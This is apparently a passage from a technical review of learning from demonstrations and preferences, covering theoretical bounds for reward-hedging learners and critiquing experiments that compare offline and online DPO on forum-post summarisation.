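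The earlier version also includes a bound for limited data that bears directly on the choice between the two explanations. When ε_Π is 0 and optimisation is exact, the number N of recorded expert moves affects the shortfall only through

H√(log(2|R|/δ) / N).

The bound no longer depends on the size of the policy class, but one term still depends on the size of the reward class. In the maze of 100 squares, a learner that can choose any move in any square has ε_Π = 0. With 100 candidate goals, the bound requires about 830 independently recorded moves to keep the reward-class term to at most a tenth of the largest possible total reward, with 95% confidence. If the reward can instead mark any one move in every square as correct, there are 4^100 candidates and the bound requires about 14,200 moves. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the second learner must use more data. They suggest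 that practice can replace the human data needed to choose among policies, while the data needed to identify the reward still depends on how simple the reward is.

A learner that can't copy the expert may also waste practice in the expert's states. A robot that can't jump to the rim of a basketball hoop gains nothing from rehearsing a dunk from there, and would do better to practise a layup. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues show that resets should cover the states visited by the best policy the learner can carry out. Recordings from a similar robot can supply these states, even if that robot performed poorly. In their simulated control tasks, results improved when the reset data better covered the states this policy visits.

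### Coverage and on-policy samples in language models

According to the argument from interaction, online fine-tuning of language models outperforms offline fine-tuning because the policy trains on its own answers. One version of the argument is about coverage, which is how well the preference data represent the answers a policy might give. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that offline methods such as DPO can need data that cover all possible answers, while online methods can succeed with data that cover only the answers of policies close to the reference policy.

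Suppose again that no rater has seen answer C, and that the reference policy gives it a probability of 1%. DPO can fit the comparisons of A and B equally well with a policy that gives C 90%. Online fine-tuning samples from the policy and penalises it for giving C much more probability than the reference does. If the reward model's scores lie between 0 and 3 and the KL penalty has a weight of 1, the optimal policy gives C at most about 17%, however wrong the reward model's score for C is. The equivalence theorem for the two methods doesn't apply here, because DPO's implicit rewards have no such limits.

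Researchers at Google DeepMind tested explanations of this kind in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They found that online methods performed clearly better, and concluded that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could convincingly explain the gap alone. Policies trained offline were better at classifying pairs of answers but worse at writing answers than policies trained online. The researchers regard sampling from the current policy (on-policy sampling) as pivotal.

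It is unclear what a language model could learn from such samples. Its dynamics are already known, and by the data-processing inequality, scoring more samples adds no information about human judgement. The samples add new information only if people rate them or a program tests them.

They can still help with computation, because they let the optimiser correct the answers the policy is likely to produce. Many of these will differ from anything the raters saw, including answers that continue from the policy's own mistakes. Training on them improves the policy only if the reward model scores them correctly. So in this setting the argument from interaction depends on whether a reward learned from limited comparisons generalises better than a policy does.

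### Observations that would separate the two explanations

With unlimited human data, a benefit that comes from a simple reward should disappear, but a benefit that comes from interaction can remain if the learner is unable to copy the expert. For example, more recordings won't make a robot's legs strong enough to match a person's movements. Testing which explanation is right requires a learner with this kind of limit, because both benefits vanish when the policy class contains the expert's policy and data are plentiful. They nearly vanished when cloning used 25 demonstrations.

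Another test would keep the environment, the demonstrations and the amount of practice fixed and make only the reward more complex. If IRL kept its advantage with a reward that can assign a separate value to every state and action, the cause would have to be interaction. If the advantage shrank as the reward became nearly as complex as the policy, that would support the simple-reward explanation. AdRIL's result on HalfCheetah supports the interaction explanation, but the experiment didn't vary the reward's complexity.

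In text generation the dynamics are known, which removes much of the ambiguity. This is one reason to take seriously the tests that Swamy and colleagues ran on summarisation. Researchers can also compare how well a reward model and a directly fitted policy judge held-out preferences before either generates any text. If the reward model already judges better after both are trained on the same small set of comparisons, interaction can't be the reason. If the two judge equally well and online fine-tuning still produces better answers, sampling or optimisation is the more likely cause.

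Shortening a task to a single decision does not help distinguish the two explanations, because both predict that the advantage of IRL will disappear. The change removes the later steps in which errors could compound, but it also removes the planning that makes a policy more complex than its reward.

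## What can be proved from correct demonstrations alone

A collection of worked solutions contains only good answers, and a learner that studies it can't test its own attempts. Joshi and colleagues prove that a small reward class can still reduce the number of examples needed.

In this setting, an expert answers each training question once, and the learner then has to answer new questions from the same source. A whole answer counts as a single action. Its reward lies between 0 and 1, and in the simplest case it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The learner never observes the reward. It succeeds if its average reward on new questions is within ε of the expert's. Its answers don't have to match the expert's, since a maths problem may have millions of correct solutions that differ only in wording.

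### Two assumptions about the expert

The usual analysis of behavioural cloning assumes that the expert's policy belongs to a small class, and puts no restriction on the reward. Joshi and colleagues instead allow any expert and assume that the reward belongs to a small class. If the demonstrations are students' proofs, their assumption requires only a model of what makes a proof correct, not a model of how particular students write up their proofs.

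If the expert is always correct, the second assumption is weaker, because a small reward class can go with a huge policy class. Suppose there are ten questions with three correct answers each, and the reward class contains only the true reward. On each question, the expert may choose among the three correct answers in any proportions. Even if we count only experts who choose evenly among one, two or all three of them, there are seven possibilities per question and 7^10, or about 280 million, policies in total.

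The reverse can't happen, because we can turn each policy into a reward that marks its possible answers as correct, which gives a reward class no larger than the policy class. If the expert is always correct, every answer marked correct by the reward built from the expert's policy is truly correct. A learner whose answers satisfy that reward 95% of the time is then right at least 95% of the time under the true reward, whatever that is. So any method that works for small reward classes also works for small policy classes, with the same number of demonstrations. This fails if the expert makes mistakes, because the constructed reward would mark those as correct too.

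### Where maximum likelihood fails

Joshi and colleagues try the two most natural policy classes for maximum likelihood to search. The first contains every policy that is optimal for some reward in the reward class.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions, each with two possible answers, 0 and 1. The true reward is strict and accepts only 0, so the expert always answers 0. A lenient reward that accepts both answers still fits the data after ten demonstrations, and it allows a policy that answers 0 on the questions it has seen and 1 on all the others. This policy gives the demonstrated answers a probability of 1, the highest possible likelihood, but it is right on at most 1% of questions. The same problem arises for any number of demonstrations if the set of questions is large enough.

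A policy that answers 0 everywhere has the same likelihood, and a neural network would probably learn that one because it is simpler. The theorem shows only that likelihood doesn't distinguish the good policy from the bad one, so if cloning succeeds here, something else in training must favor the good policy.

The second policy class has one policy for each reward, which chooses uniformly at random among the answers that reward accepts. This class is as large as the reward class, but it may not contain the expert's policy. Suppose there is one question with 200 possible answers. Reward 1 accepts 100 of them and reward 2, the true reward, accepts 101. The only answer both accept is the one the expert always gives. Each demonstration has probability 1/100 under the first policy and 1/101 under the second, so maximum likelihood picks the first, by a wider margin with each additional demonstration.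 That policy is correct only when it chooses the shared answer, which happens 1% of the time.

For this second class, enough demonstrations still guarantee that the chosen policy gives at least one correct answer a probability of at least 1/κ on nearly every question, where κ is the largest number of answers that any reward accepts for one question. For essays, κ is so large that the guarantee has little value.

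In the second example, repeating the expert's answer would have been right every time, so a cloner whose policy class allowed this would have succeeded. The theorems show that a small reward class isn't enough to make maximum likelihood work, even with perfect demonstrations, but they don't show that every form of cloning fails.

### A learner that hedges over rewards

The learner that Joshi and colleagues propose never settles on one reward. For rewards that are 0 or 1 and an expert who is always correct, it gives every candidate reward a weight of 1 and then goes through the demonstrations once. For each question:

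1. It picks the answer with the most support, where the support for an answer is the total weight of the rewards that accept it.
2. It looks at the expert's answer and sets the weight of every reward that rejects this answer to 0.
3. It doubles the weight of every reward that accepts the expert's answer but rejects the learner's.

Suppose there are five candidate rewards. On the first question, one accepts only answer B, two accept both A and B, and two accept only A. Answer A has support 4 and B has support 3, so the learner picks A. The expert's answer is B. The weights of the two rewards that accept only A drop to 0, the weight of the one that accepts only B rises to 2, and the other two weights stay at 1. The total weight falls from 5 to 4.

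The learner can't tell whether A was a mistake, since two of the remaining rewards accept it. The doubling in step 3 gives the reward that accepts only B more influence on the next answer, in case that reward is the true one and A was a mistake.

The learner's answer has at least as much support as the expert's, so the rewards that accept only the learner's answer weigh at least as much as those that accept only the expert's. The learner removes the first group and doubles the weights in the second, so the total weight never rises. The weight of the true reward doubles with every mistake and never drops to 0. After M mistakes it is 2^M, which can't exceed the initial total |R|, the number of candidates. The learner therefore makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, however many demonstrations it sees. With 1,024 candidates, it makes at most 10.

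Without the doubling, the method would be a majority vote among the rewards that fit the data, which can need far more examples. If each question had two possible answers and only one were correct, every mistake would eliminate at least half of the remaining rewards. When several answers can be correct, most of the rewards that count a wrong answer as correct may also count the expert's answer as correct, so they are not eliminated. Joshi and colleagues construct a class of 1,024 rewards for which the majority vote makes at least 511 mistakes.

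To answer new questions, the learner keeps the successive policies from its pass through the m demonstrations and picks one of them at random each time. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

(16 log|R| + 12 log(2/δ)) / m,

with logarithms to base 2. For an error of 0.1 and a confidence of 0.95, this gives about 2,200 demonstrations for a thousand candidate rewards and about 3,800 for a million. Neither the number of possible answers nor the number of correct ones appears in the formula. The expert may also choose among correct answers in a different way each time, even in response to earlier questions.

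In an open grid, many routes tie for shortest, and accepting any of them lowers the number of demonstrations required when the grid is large enough. For a 10-by-10 grid with an unknown goal, the standard count for copying the expert's exact moves was about 638 demonstrations. The new formula, which treats a whole walk as one answer and accepts any shortest route, gives about 1,700 because its constants are larger. For a 30-by-30 grid, copying requires about 5,900 demonstrations by the standard count, because there are far more ways to break ties, while the new formula gives about 2,200. Both learners have the map, so the difference comes entirely from the ties.

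### Imperfect experts and several attempts

If the expert sometimes makes mistakes, the learner can't discard a reward for rejecting one of the expert's answers. It lowers the weight by a smaller factor instead, depending on how poor the answer would be under that reward. Let Δ be an upper limit on how far the expert's average reward falls below the best possible. The number of demonstrations needed is then of order

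log|R|/ε + Δ log|R|/ε².

Suppose the expert is right 95% of the time, every question has a correct answer, and the learner may do at most one percentage point worse than the expert. Leaving out constants, the bound is then 600 log|R| demonstrations. Joshi and colleagues believe that Syed and Schapire's method can be adapted to this setting, but its guarantee would be of order log|R|/ε² even for a perfect expert, or 10,000 log|R| here. The learner must know a suitable value of Δ in advance to get the better rate, because its step size depends on Δ. The rate for cloning by maximum likelihood worsens in much the same way when the expert is imperfect, with the size of the policy class in place of |R|.

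*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) proves that a learner that gives one answer can't avoid the slower rate in general. The paper's example has one question and two possible answers, one good and one bad. Suppose the expert gives the good answer 52% of the time and the learner has to reach 51%. Guessing reaches only 50%, so the learner must find out which answer the expert prefers. It needs about 1,700 demonstrations for the more frequent answer to be the good one with 95% probability, and halving the expert's margin over 50% would quadruple that number.

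The difficulty disappears if the learner may give both answers. Benchmarks often allow this with pass@k, a measure that counts only the best of a system's k answers. For a perfect expert, Joshi and colleagues extend their learner to choose k answers one at a time, each with the most support among the rewards that accept none of the earlier answers. When a reward accepts the expert's answer but none of the learner's, its weight is multiplied by k + 1 instead of 2. The learner then fails on at most log|R| / log(k + 1) questions. With 1,024 candidate rewards, this limit is 10 for one answer, 5 for three answers and 2 for thirty-one. Joshi and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from constants.

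Joshi and colleagues left open whether several answers also help when the expert is imperfect. Chakraborty and Ma show that two are enough to restore the faster rate, whatever the quality of the expert. For a class of N rewards, the numbers of demonstrations are of the following orders, leaving out the terms for confidence:

| Expert | One answer | k answers, k at least 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | log N / ε | log N / (ε log k) |
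| Arbitrary | log N / ε² | log N / (ε log k) |

The comparison favours the learner, since it compares the learner's best of k answers with a single answer from the expert. It also assumes that someone can tell which of the k answers is best. That is reasonable for a program with tests or a proof that a computer can check, but in those cases a verifier already exists. When nobody can recognise the best answer, the second column doesn't apply.

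Chakraborty and Ma find that requiring one policy to match the expert under every reward in the class at once preserves the faster rate in ε but can remove the division by log k.

### What the guarantee costs

The reward class must be finite and contain the true reward. Joshi and colleagues suggest thinking of it as all the settings of a network's parameters. With 32 bits per parameter, log₂|R| is then at most 32 times the number of parameters. For a network with a million parameters, the formula would require about five billion demonstrations for an error of 0.1. The formula is useful only if the reward class is much smaller than the set of all networks of the size people normally train. Joshi and colleagues do not specify which class to use in practice.

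Computation is a greater obstacle. The learner stores a separate weight for every candidate reward, so its memory grows exponentially with the number of parameters. It must also find the answer with the most support among all possible answers, and for text there are too many to check one by one. Joshi and colleagues envision simplified versions that might be practical, but they have not built one for language models.

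The policy it returns may also not be optimal for any single reward in the class, which makes it improper in the sense Swamy and colleagues use. They hypothesize that the data saving comes from searching only policies that are optimal for some reward in the class. Joshi and colleagues also describe a proper rule, which looks for an answer that is correct under every remaining reward, but it can need a number of examples proportional to |R| instead of log|R|. They don't know whether a better proper rule exists. So in the setting where a saving from demonstrations alone has been proved, the best method known does not restrict its search to that smaller class of policies.

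For infinite classes, demonstrations can be far less informative than other kinds of data. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compares demonstrations with two alternatives. In one, the learner sees every correct answer to each training question. In the other, it proposes an answer and finds out whether that answer is correct.

One of their examples has three answers, 1, 2 and 3. In most of the candidate rewards, 1 is always correct, together with either 2 or 3, depending on the question. In the remaining one, 2 and 3 are always correct and 1 is always wrong. A learner that can ask whether 1 is correct needs to ask only once. If so, it can always answer 1, and if not, it can always answer 2. But if the learner only sees demonstrations from an expert who never answers 1, it can't tell which case it is in. On new questions, answering 1 could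 be wrong every time, and guessing between 2 and 3 could be wrong half the time. Even the best mixture of the two can be wrong on a third of new questions, and no number of demonstrations helps if there are always new questions.

Some infinite classes can be learned from demonstrations, but slowly. If each question has at most ℓ correct answers, Hanneke and colleagues show that the number of demonstrations needed to reach error ε can grow as 1/ε^ℓ, while about 1/ε full sets of correct answers or right-or-wrong responses would suffice. With three correct answers and an error of 0.1, that is 1,000 demonstrations compared with 10 full sets or responses, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a finite class, the number of demonstrations can't grow this fast as ε shrinks, because Joshi and colleagues' bound applies.

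### The reward remains unknown

In the example with the strict and lenient rewards, the demonstrations never show which reward is true. The learner still answers correctly, because 0 is correct under both. But it has not learned to judge answers. If it used the lenient reward to check other people's answers, it would accept every wrong one.

Joshi and colleagues reserve the name "inverse reinforcement learning" for methods that recover a reward that explains the expert's behaviour, which they argue demonstrations alone can't guarantee, even with a small reward class. They instead describe their own method, along with those of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire, as hedging over rewards. The reward these methods use at any one stage may be very different from the true one, so it is an overstatement to say that such a learner has "learned a verifier".

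Cloning the expert's exact behaviour can be impossible even when maximising the reward is trivial. Suppose the only candidate reward accepts every answer. A learner then earns the maximum reward without seeing any demonstrations. But if there are infinitely many questions and the expert's choices follow no pattern, no fixed number of demonstrations is enough to reproduce those choices.

Even complete knowledge of the expert's policy wouldn't identify the reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, study the feasible set, which contains every reward consistent with the expert's behaviour. This set is unbounded under all three standard models of how an expert's behaviour depends on the reward, including the optimal and soft-optimal ones. Rewards in the set can also lead to different behaviour once the environment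 changes. For example, an expert who always walks down a corridor to a goal in a maze may want to reach the goal or may simply like the corridor, and these two rewards lead to the same behaviour until the corridor is blocked.

Choosing among the feasible rewards then requires a further rule. Lazzati and Metelli propose averaging over a bounded part of the feasible set, and derive a formula for the average reward. They show that the more obvious choice, treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, favours some expert policies over others before anyone has seen a demonstration.

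More demonstrators can narrow the feasible set of reward functions. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), each demonstrator comes with a stated limit on how far their behaviour falls short of the best. Each limit rules out some reward functions, and the feasible set contains those that remain. A new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if their limit is low enough and they spend enough time on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator used. For example, if earlier demonstrators used 50 pairs and the new one spends 20% of their time on others, a limit below 0.004 is enough when the rewards for all pairs add up to 1.

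But a constant reward is consistent with any demonstrator, so it always remains a candidate. Kim and colleagues have to add criteria to avoid choosing it. Their method also relies on the stated limits, which are human judgements that ordinary demonstrations don't include.

This ambiguity matters if someone wants to reuse the reward in a changed environment or use it to judge another system's answers, but not if the learner only has to answer more questions of the same kind. A guarantee that the learner performs well on the original task is therefore not enough to support the original argument that a reward is more transferable than a policy.

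### A saving without planning

Swamy and colleagues expect no advantage from learning a reward first when a single action completes the task, because the policy is then no more complex than the reward. Joshi and colleagues prove an advantage even though they treat a whole answer as one action.

The two arguments assume different experts. A soft-optimal expert gives equally good answers equal probability, so each reward has only one policy and there are no more policies than rewards. Joshi and colleagues' expert may choose among the correct answers in any way, so each reward has many optimal policies. Their learner needs less data because it doesn't try to learn how the expert chooses. It would still need less data if every answer were a single token, but not if each question had only one correct answer, because each reward would then have a single optimal policy.

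The example with 200 answers shows that this saving also depends on hedging between the two rewards. Maximum likelihood failed there even though it searched only one policy per reward, and IRL with an entropy bonus fails in the same way if it must choose one of the rewards. With an entropy weight of 0.05, it chooses reward 1, as maximum likelihood does, and its policy is right only about 1% of the time. If it can also use weighted averages of the two rewards, it chooses a nearly equal mixture, under which the expert's answer scores 1 and every other answer scores about 0.5. The resulting policy gives the expert's answer about 99% of the time. This policy is nearly optimal for both rewards, but neither reward alone leads to it.

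Planning still affects how much computation is needed, since in Joshi and colleagues' analysis it is part of finding the answer with the most support. But their theorem is only about the number of demonstrations, so it doesn't show whether planning makes a policy harder for a network to learn.

### When the learner also sees which answers fail

Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, prove an advantage for learning with a verifier, but from different data. They start with a pretrained language model that can use up to H tokens per problem. Each token gets a reward of 0 until the model reaches the correct solution, and 1 after that. If H is 1,000, a model that solves the problem at token 300 gets a total reward of about 700, and one that solves it at token 900 gets about 100.

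The verifier-free learner receives n correct solutions from an expert. The expert is the best policy within a fixed distance of the pretrained model, and may still produce solutions of very different lengths. The verifier-based learner receives n attempts by the pretrained model, each labelled with its reward. It finds all the verifiers that fit these labels well, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across them.

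The result depends on two conditions:

- The pretrained model must be heterogeneous, meaning that its solutions to the same problem differ widely in how many tokens they need.
- Its rewards must be anti-concentrated. On every problem, it must have at least some fixed probability c of producing a solution that beats its own average by a certain margin.

Under the first condition, every verifier-free method has a shortfall of order H/√n for some expert and reward. Under the second, the verifier-based learner's shortfall is at most of order

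H log|R| / (cn),

where R is the class of candidate verifiers. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and 10,000 examples, H/√n is 10 and H/n is 0.1, before constants, log|R| and c. If the number of examples grows in proportion to the token budget, the difference between the two learners grows as √H.

The verifier-based learner gets labels that show which attempts failed and how quickly the others succeeded, while the cloner gets only correct solutions, without scores. Setlur and colleagues state that they don't assume verification is easier to learn than generation, so their theorem is not evidence that a verifier can be learned from fewer demonstrations. It compares n expert solutions with n labels, which may also take very different amounts of human work to produce.

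This lower bound doesn't contradict Joshi and colleagues' faster rate, because the expert is imperfect under the reward used here. All the expert's solutions are correct, but some are slow. With an imperfect expert, a learner that gives one answer may need on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations. If every correct solution counted equally, the same expert would be optimal, and Joshi and colleagues' learner would reach the faster rate without any labels, provided the reward class was small enough.

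Setlur and colleagues ran their main experiment on the MATH benchmark, using Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The cloned model learned from sequences in which several wrong attempts came before a correct one. The alternative sampled many short solutions from the pretrained model and used a trained verifier to choose the best. It was about eight times more efficient in its use of tokens when the amount of training data was fixed, and about six times more efficient in its use of training data when the token budget was fixed. Part of this advantage may come from how the sequences were designed, since the cloned model also learned to imitate the wrong attempts.

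On problems where the pretrained model's solutions varied little, the cloned model did better than the verifier. The same happened in a smaller experiment with GPT-2 XL, where a model had to produce a hidden sequence of tokens, and Setlur and colleagues attribute this mainly to a less accurate verifier. So even with labels for right and wrong answers, learning a verifier was better than cloning only when the expert's behaviour was varied enough to be hard to copy.

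## Experiments that remove the gap

If online fine-tuning does better because a good reward is simpler than a good policy, its advantage should disappear on tasks where the two are equally complex. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction with language models that summarise forum posts. They measured the advantage on the ordinary task, looked for evidence against five other explanations, and then altered the task in two ways to make judging a summary no simpler than writing one.

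The experiments used Pythia models from 2023, which are small (1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters) and now old. The human data were preferences, so the results apply to learning from demonstrations only by analogy.

### Design

The posts come from TL;DR, a public dataset that also contains human-written summaries and human judgements of pairs of summaries. Each model first learned to summarise by behavioural cloning on about 117,000 examples, and every later run started from the resulting network. Summaries could be up to 53 tokens long.

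The offline method made one pass over about 92,900 comparisons with the DPO loss. The online method used the same comparisons in two stages:

1. Train a reward model on the comparisons, starting from the same network.
2. For each post, sample 25 summaries from the policy, rank them with the reward model, and train the policy with the DPO loss to prefer the best of the 25 to the worst.

Using DPO in the second stage is a useful precaution because some earlier studies compared offline DPO with an online algorithm that has a different loss, and the loss could have caused the difference in results. The researchers also drew all the samples in one batch before online training began, whereas some online methods keep sampling as the policy changes. This saved computation and kept the two methods more alike.

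They scored each policy by its win rate, which is the percentage of 600 test posts for which GPT-4o preferred the policy's summary to a human-written one. They ran each method with three random seeds.

### The advantage on ordinary summaries

| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
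| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the cloned policy | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online training from the cloned policy takes as many update steps as one pass of offline DPO, and it scored 6.4 points higher with the smaller model and 5.9 points higher with the larger one. Continuing online from the offline policy takes as many steps in total as two offline passes, and it scored 7.1 points higher with the smaller model. With only 600 posts, a single win rate near 50% has a standard error of about two points, so one such difference between single runs would not be conclusive. Averaging over seeds reduces the error, and online training scored higher in all three matched comparisons.

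The smaller model improved from 49.7% to 59.3% without any new human judgements, because the reward model had learned from the same comparisons that the policy had already trained on. Swamy and colleagues conclude that there is more "juice to squeeze" from reward models than from policies.

Online training might have exploited a quirk in GPT-4o's judgments. In the March 2025 preprint, Swamy and colleagues therefore also scored policies without GPT-4o, by how well they explained the human comparisons, with a penalty for departing from the reference policy. A round of online training improved the offline policy's score, which makes a quirk of the judge a less likely explanation. But in their theory, offline and online methods both optimise this same objective. If the researchers computed the score on the training comparisons, offline DPO had not finished optimising it, and poor optimisation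 could account for some of the gap. The later version of the paper omits the scoring without GPT-4o.

They describe the training data as the only difference between the two methods, but the data differ in several ways at once. The online policy trains on its own summaries, while the offline policy trains on summaries from many other sources. An online pair is the best and worst of 25 candidates, and an offline pair is whichever two summaries the raters saw. The reward model labels the online pairs, and people label the offline ones. Any of these differences might help the online policy.

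The loss may also differ between online and offline DPO. According to the appendix, online DPO multiplies the network's raw outputs by ten to match the low sampling temperature. The appendix doesn't mention this step for offline DPO. If offline training omitted it, a given change in the raw outputs affected the online loss about ten times as much as the offline loss.

### Samples, regularisation and optimisation

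Swamy and colleagues did not run a separate experiment to test whether a policy learns more from feedback on its own answers. Their only argument against this explanation is the data-processing inequality. The inequality rules out new information as the cause, but such feedback could still reduce the computation needed for learning.

Another possibility is that offline DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference, because its data don't cover all the answers the policy might give. The researchers accept that this contributes to the gap, but give four reasons to think it isn't the whole cause:

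- Earlier studies added an explicit penalty for leaving the reference policy to DPO, and this didn't fully close the gap.
- SimPO, an offline method with no reference policy, does well on several benchmarks.
- Online methods also win on some tasks where staying near the reference matters little.
- Their own offline and online runs used the same form of regularisation.

The last reason is weak. Coverage theory predicts that the same penalty will work worse when the training data don't include the policy's own answers, so using one formula for both methods doesn't equalise its effect. Also, when online training starts from the offline policy, the penalty measures distance from that policy, so the learner can move further from the original reference.

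The third explanation is that online training is an easier optimisation problem. The researchers first point out that both methods minimise the same loss. They then consider a subtler version, in which extra samples reduce the computation needed to find a solution without adding information. Filling in more squares of a Sudoku, for example, makes the rest easier to solve, even if the original clues already determined the answer.

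To test this, they added posts from the cloning dataset to the online stage, sampled summaries of them, and labelled the summaries with the existing reward model. This nearly tripled the online training set without adding any human judgements. The win rate rose from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. Both gains are well within the sampling error.

So more samples of this kind hardly help once the policy has tens of thousands. But the benefit of redundant samples could have levelled off before that point. A stronger test, which the experiment did not run, would start with very few online samples and add more, or replace old samples with new ones as the policy changes.

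### A narrower dataset

The human comparisons cover summaries from a wide range of models. If reward models are better than policies at using such varied data, a narrower dataset should reduce the advantage of online training. Swamy and colleagues built this narrower dataset by sampling two summaries of each post from the cloned 1.4-billion-parameter policy and using GPT-4o to pick the better one.

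Offline DPO on these pairs had a win rate of 56.8%. Online DPO reached 58.8% from the cloned policy and 65.2% from the offline policy. Continuing online thus added 8.4 points, compared with 9.6 on the human data. The researchers reasonably take this as evidence that online training doesn't depend on varied data. But they didn't report a second offline pass here, so some of the 8.4 points could come from extra training.

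The other comparison is less favourable to their hypothesis. When both methods started from the cloned policy, the online advantage fell from 6.4 points to 2.0. They find this unsurprising, because both methods now train on samples from the same policy and differ mainly in whether GPT-4o or the reward model labels them. But under the hypothesis, the gap comes from the relative complexity of rewards and policies, which this change was not supposed to affect. On-policy samples would explain the fall more directly, since offline DPO had lacked them before and now had them.

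The experiment can't show how much of the fall is due to the samples, because the labels also changed. GPT-4o now supplied the training labels and judged the final summaries, which could have helped offline DPO in particular. Having people label the policy's own summaries would separate the two effects.

### Reward models generalise better

The fifth explanation is that reward models generalise better than policies to unfamiliar answers. The researchers compared three ways of scoring summaries, all starting from the same network and using the same human comparisons. One was an ordinary reward model. The other two were policies used as implicit reward models, one trained with DPO and the other without a reference policy. On held-out comparisons they obtained these likelihoods:

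| Scorer | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO policy | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Policy trained without a reference | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |

The paper sometimes calls these figures validation accuracy, but the chart's title and the appendix indicate that they are likelihoods, the probability a scorer gives to the human choice. A scorer that gives both options in every pair equal probability gets 0.5. Likelihood depends on the scorer's confidence as well as its ranking. A scorer that ranked every pair correctly, but always by a margin of only 0.1, would be 100% accurate and have a likelihood of about 0.525. The evaluation multiplies the policies' log probabilities by 0.05 or by 1/53, which keeps their margins small, so the table doesn't show how much worse the policies are at ranking.

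Best-of-n selection avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. The researchers sampled up to 25 summaries of each post from cloned and offline DPO policies of both sizes, used each scorer to select one, and measured the win rate of the selected summaries. For large enough n, the reward model's selections had the highest win rate, followed by those of the policy trained without a reference and then those of the DPO policy, which is the same order as the likelihoods. The DPO policy could still improve its own output by selecting among its samples.

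This is the best evidence in the study that the advantage isn't only due to interaction, since none of the scorers had been trained on its own outputs. Swamy and colleagues don't reject the fifth explanation, but they say it doesn't explain why networks with the same starting point and data should generalise differently. They suggest the reward model has a simpler function to learn.

The training settings are another possible reason for the difference. The researchers trained the reward model at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and both kinds of policy at 3 × 10⁻⁷, each for a single pass over the data. They chose the lower rate because it gave much better results with DPO, but the best rate for writing summaries may not be the best for ranking them. Some of the difference could therefore be due to the policies learning less from their single pass. A policy may also rank poorly because its score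 depends heavily on particular tokens, a problem unrelated to how complex the true reward is.

### Small judges of large writers

The hypothesis requires a good judge of summaries to be simpler than a good writer. To look for direct evidence, the researchers trained reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and used each for best-of-n selection. The smallest reward model chose about as well as the largest among summaries from the largest policy, and a larger reward model brought no visible improvement on summaries from the smallest policy. Larger policies, however, wrote better summaries.

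Swamy and colleagues infer that representing the reward takes a smaller network than representing a good policy. This fits their hypothesis, but other causes could make reward models of different sizes perform alike. All of them learned from the same comparisons, so disagreements among raters or a shortage of data could have limited them equally. GPT-4o also judged the selected summaries by its own standards, so a larger network might have learned the raters' preferences more accurately without scoring higher on this test. The rise in validation likelihood from 0.593 to 0.610 between the two smaller reward models is weak evidence of this.

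The low sampling temperature may have hidden differences too. At a temperature of 0.1, the policy raises the probability of each possible next token to the tenth power and then rescales, so a token half as likely as the most likely token appears only about a thousandth as often. Many of the 25 summaries of a post may therefore have been nearly identical, which would leave a better judge little to choose between.

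Even if 1.4 billion parameters are enough for a good reward model, the result doesn't directly show how many examples it needs, because all three model sizes were trained on the full dataset. An experiment would support the hypothesis more strongly if the reward model reached a given accuracy with fewer comparisons than a policy needed, after both had been tuned for ranking.

### Two-word summaries

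To remove the generation-verification gap, Swamy and colleagues first simplified the policy. They limited summaries to two words (at most five tokens), which leaves almost nothing to plan. Under the hypothesis, online training should then bring little benefit.

No human preferences existed for this task, so GPT-4o wrote the pairs of summaries, chose the better of each pair, wrote the reference summaries for the test posts and judged the results. The test used 6,000 posts and the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

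Offline DPO raised the starting policy's win rate from 6.3% to 21.9%, and a further round of online DPO raised it to 23.2%. The online gain was 1.3 points, compared with 9.6 points for full-length summaries, and could be due to chance even with this larger number of posts.

The win rates suggest that two-word summaries left room for improvement, since GPT-4o still preferred its own summaries more than three times out of four. Offline DPO also improved the policy by 15.6 points. The online round then added only about 8% as much as offline DPO had, compared with about 41% on full-length summaries. Shrinking all gains by the same proportion would not produce that difference.

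A policy can improve online only if its samples include a better answer than its usual one. Two samples can diverge at dozens of tokens in a full-length summary, but at no more than five in a two-word summary. At a temperature of 0.1, the best and worst of 25 two-word summaries may often be the same phrase. Training on identical summaries cannot improve the policy, however simple or complex the reward is. Sampling at a higher temperature, or reporting how many distinct summaries each post produced, would help show whether a lack of variety limited the policy's improvement.

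The change of labeller is a smaller concern, because GPT-4o also labelled the narrower dataset of full-length summaries, and a further online round still added 8.4 points there. But the two tests differ in more than summary length, since the cloned policy wrote the summaries in that experiment and GPT-4o wrote them in this one.

The result agrees with the prediction, but explanations based on interaction predict it too. Experiments with limits of, say, 5, 10, 20 and 53 tokens would show whether the advantage grows steadily with length, but not which explanation is right.

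### A reward that depends on a hidden summary

In the second test, Swamy and colleagues kept the summaries at full length but made the reward more complex. They replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of one text appears in another in the same order. If the reference is "my dog ate my passport" and the model writes "dog ate the passport", the two share three words in order. Those are three quarters of the model's words and three fifths of the reference's, which combine into a score of about 0.67.

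Neither the policy nor the reward model had access to the reference summary. A perfect reward model would therefore need to store the reference for every post, and a policy with the same information could copy it. The researchers argue that judging and writing are about equally complex here, so online training should have no advantage.

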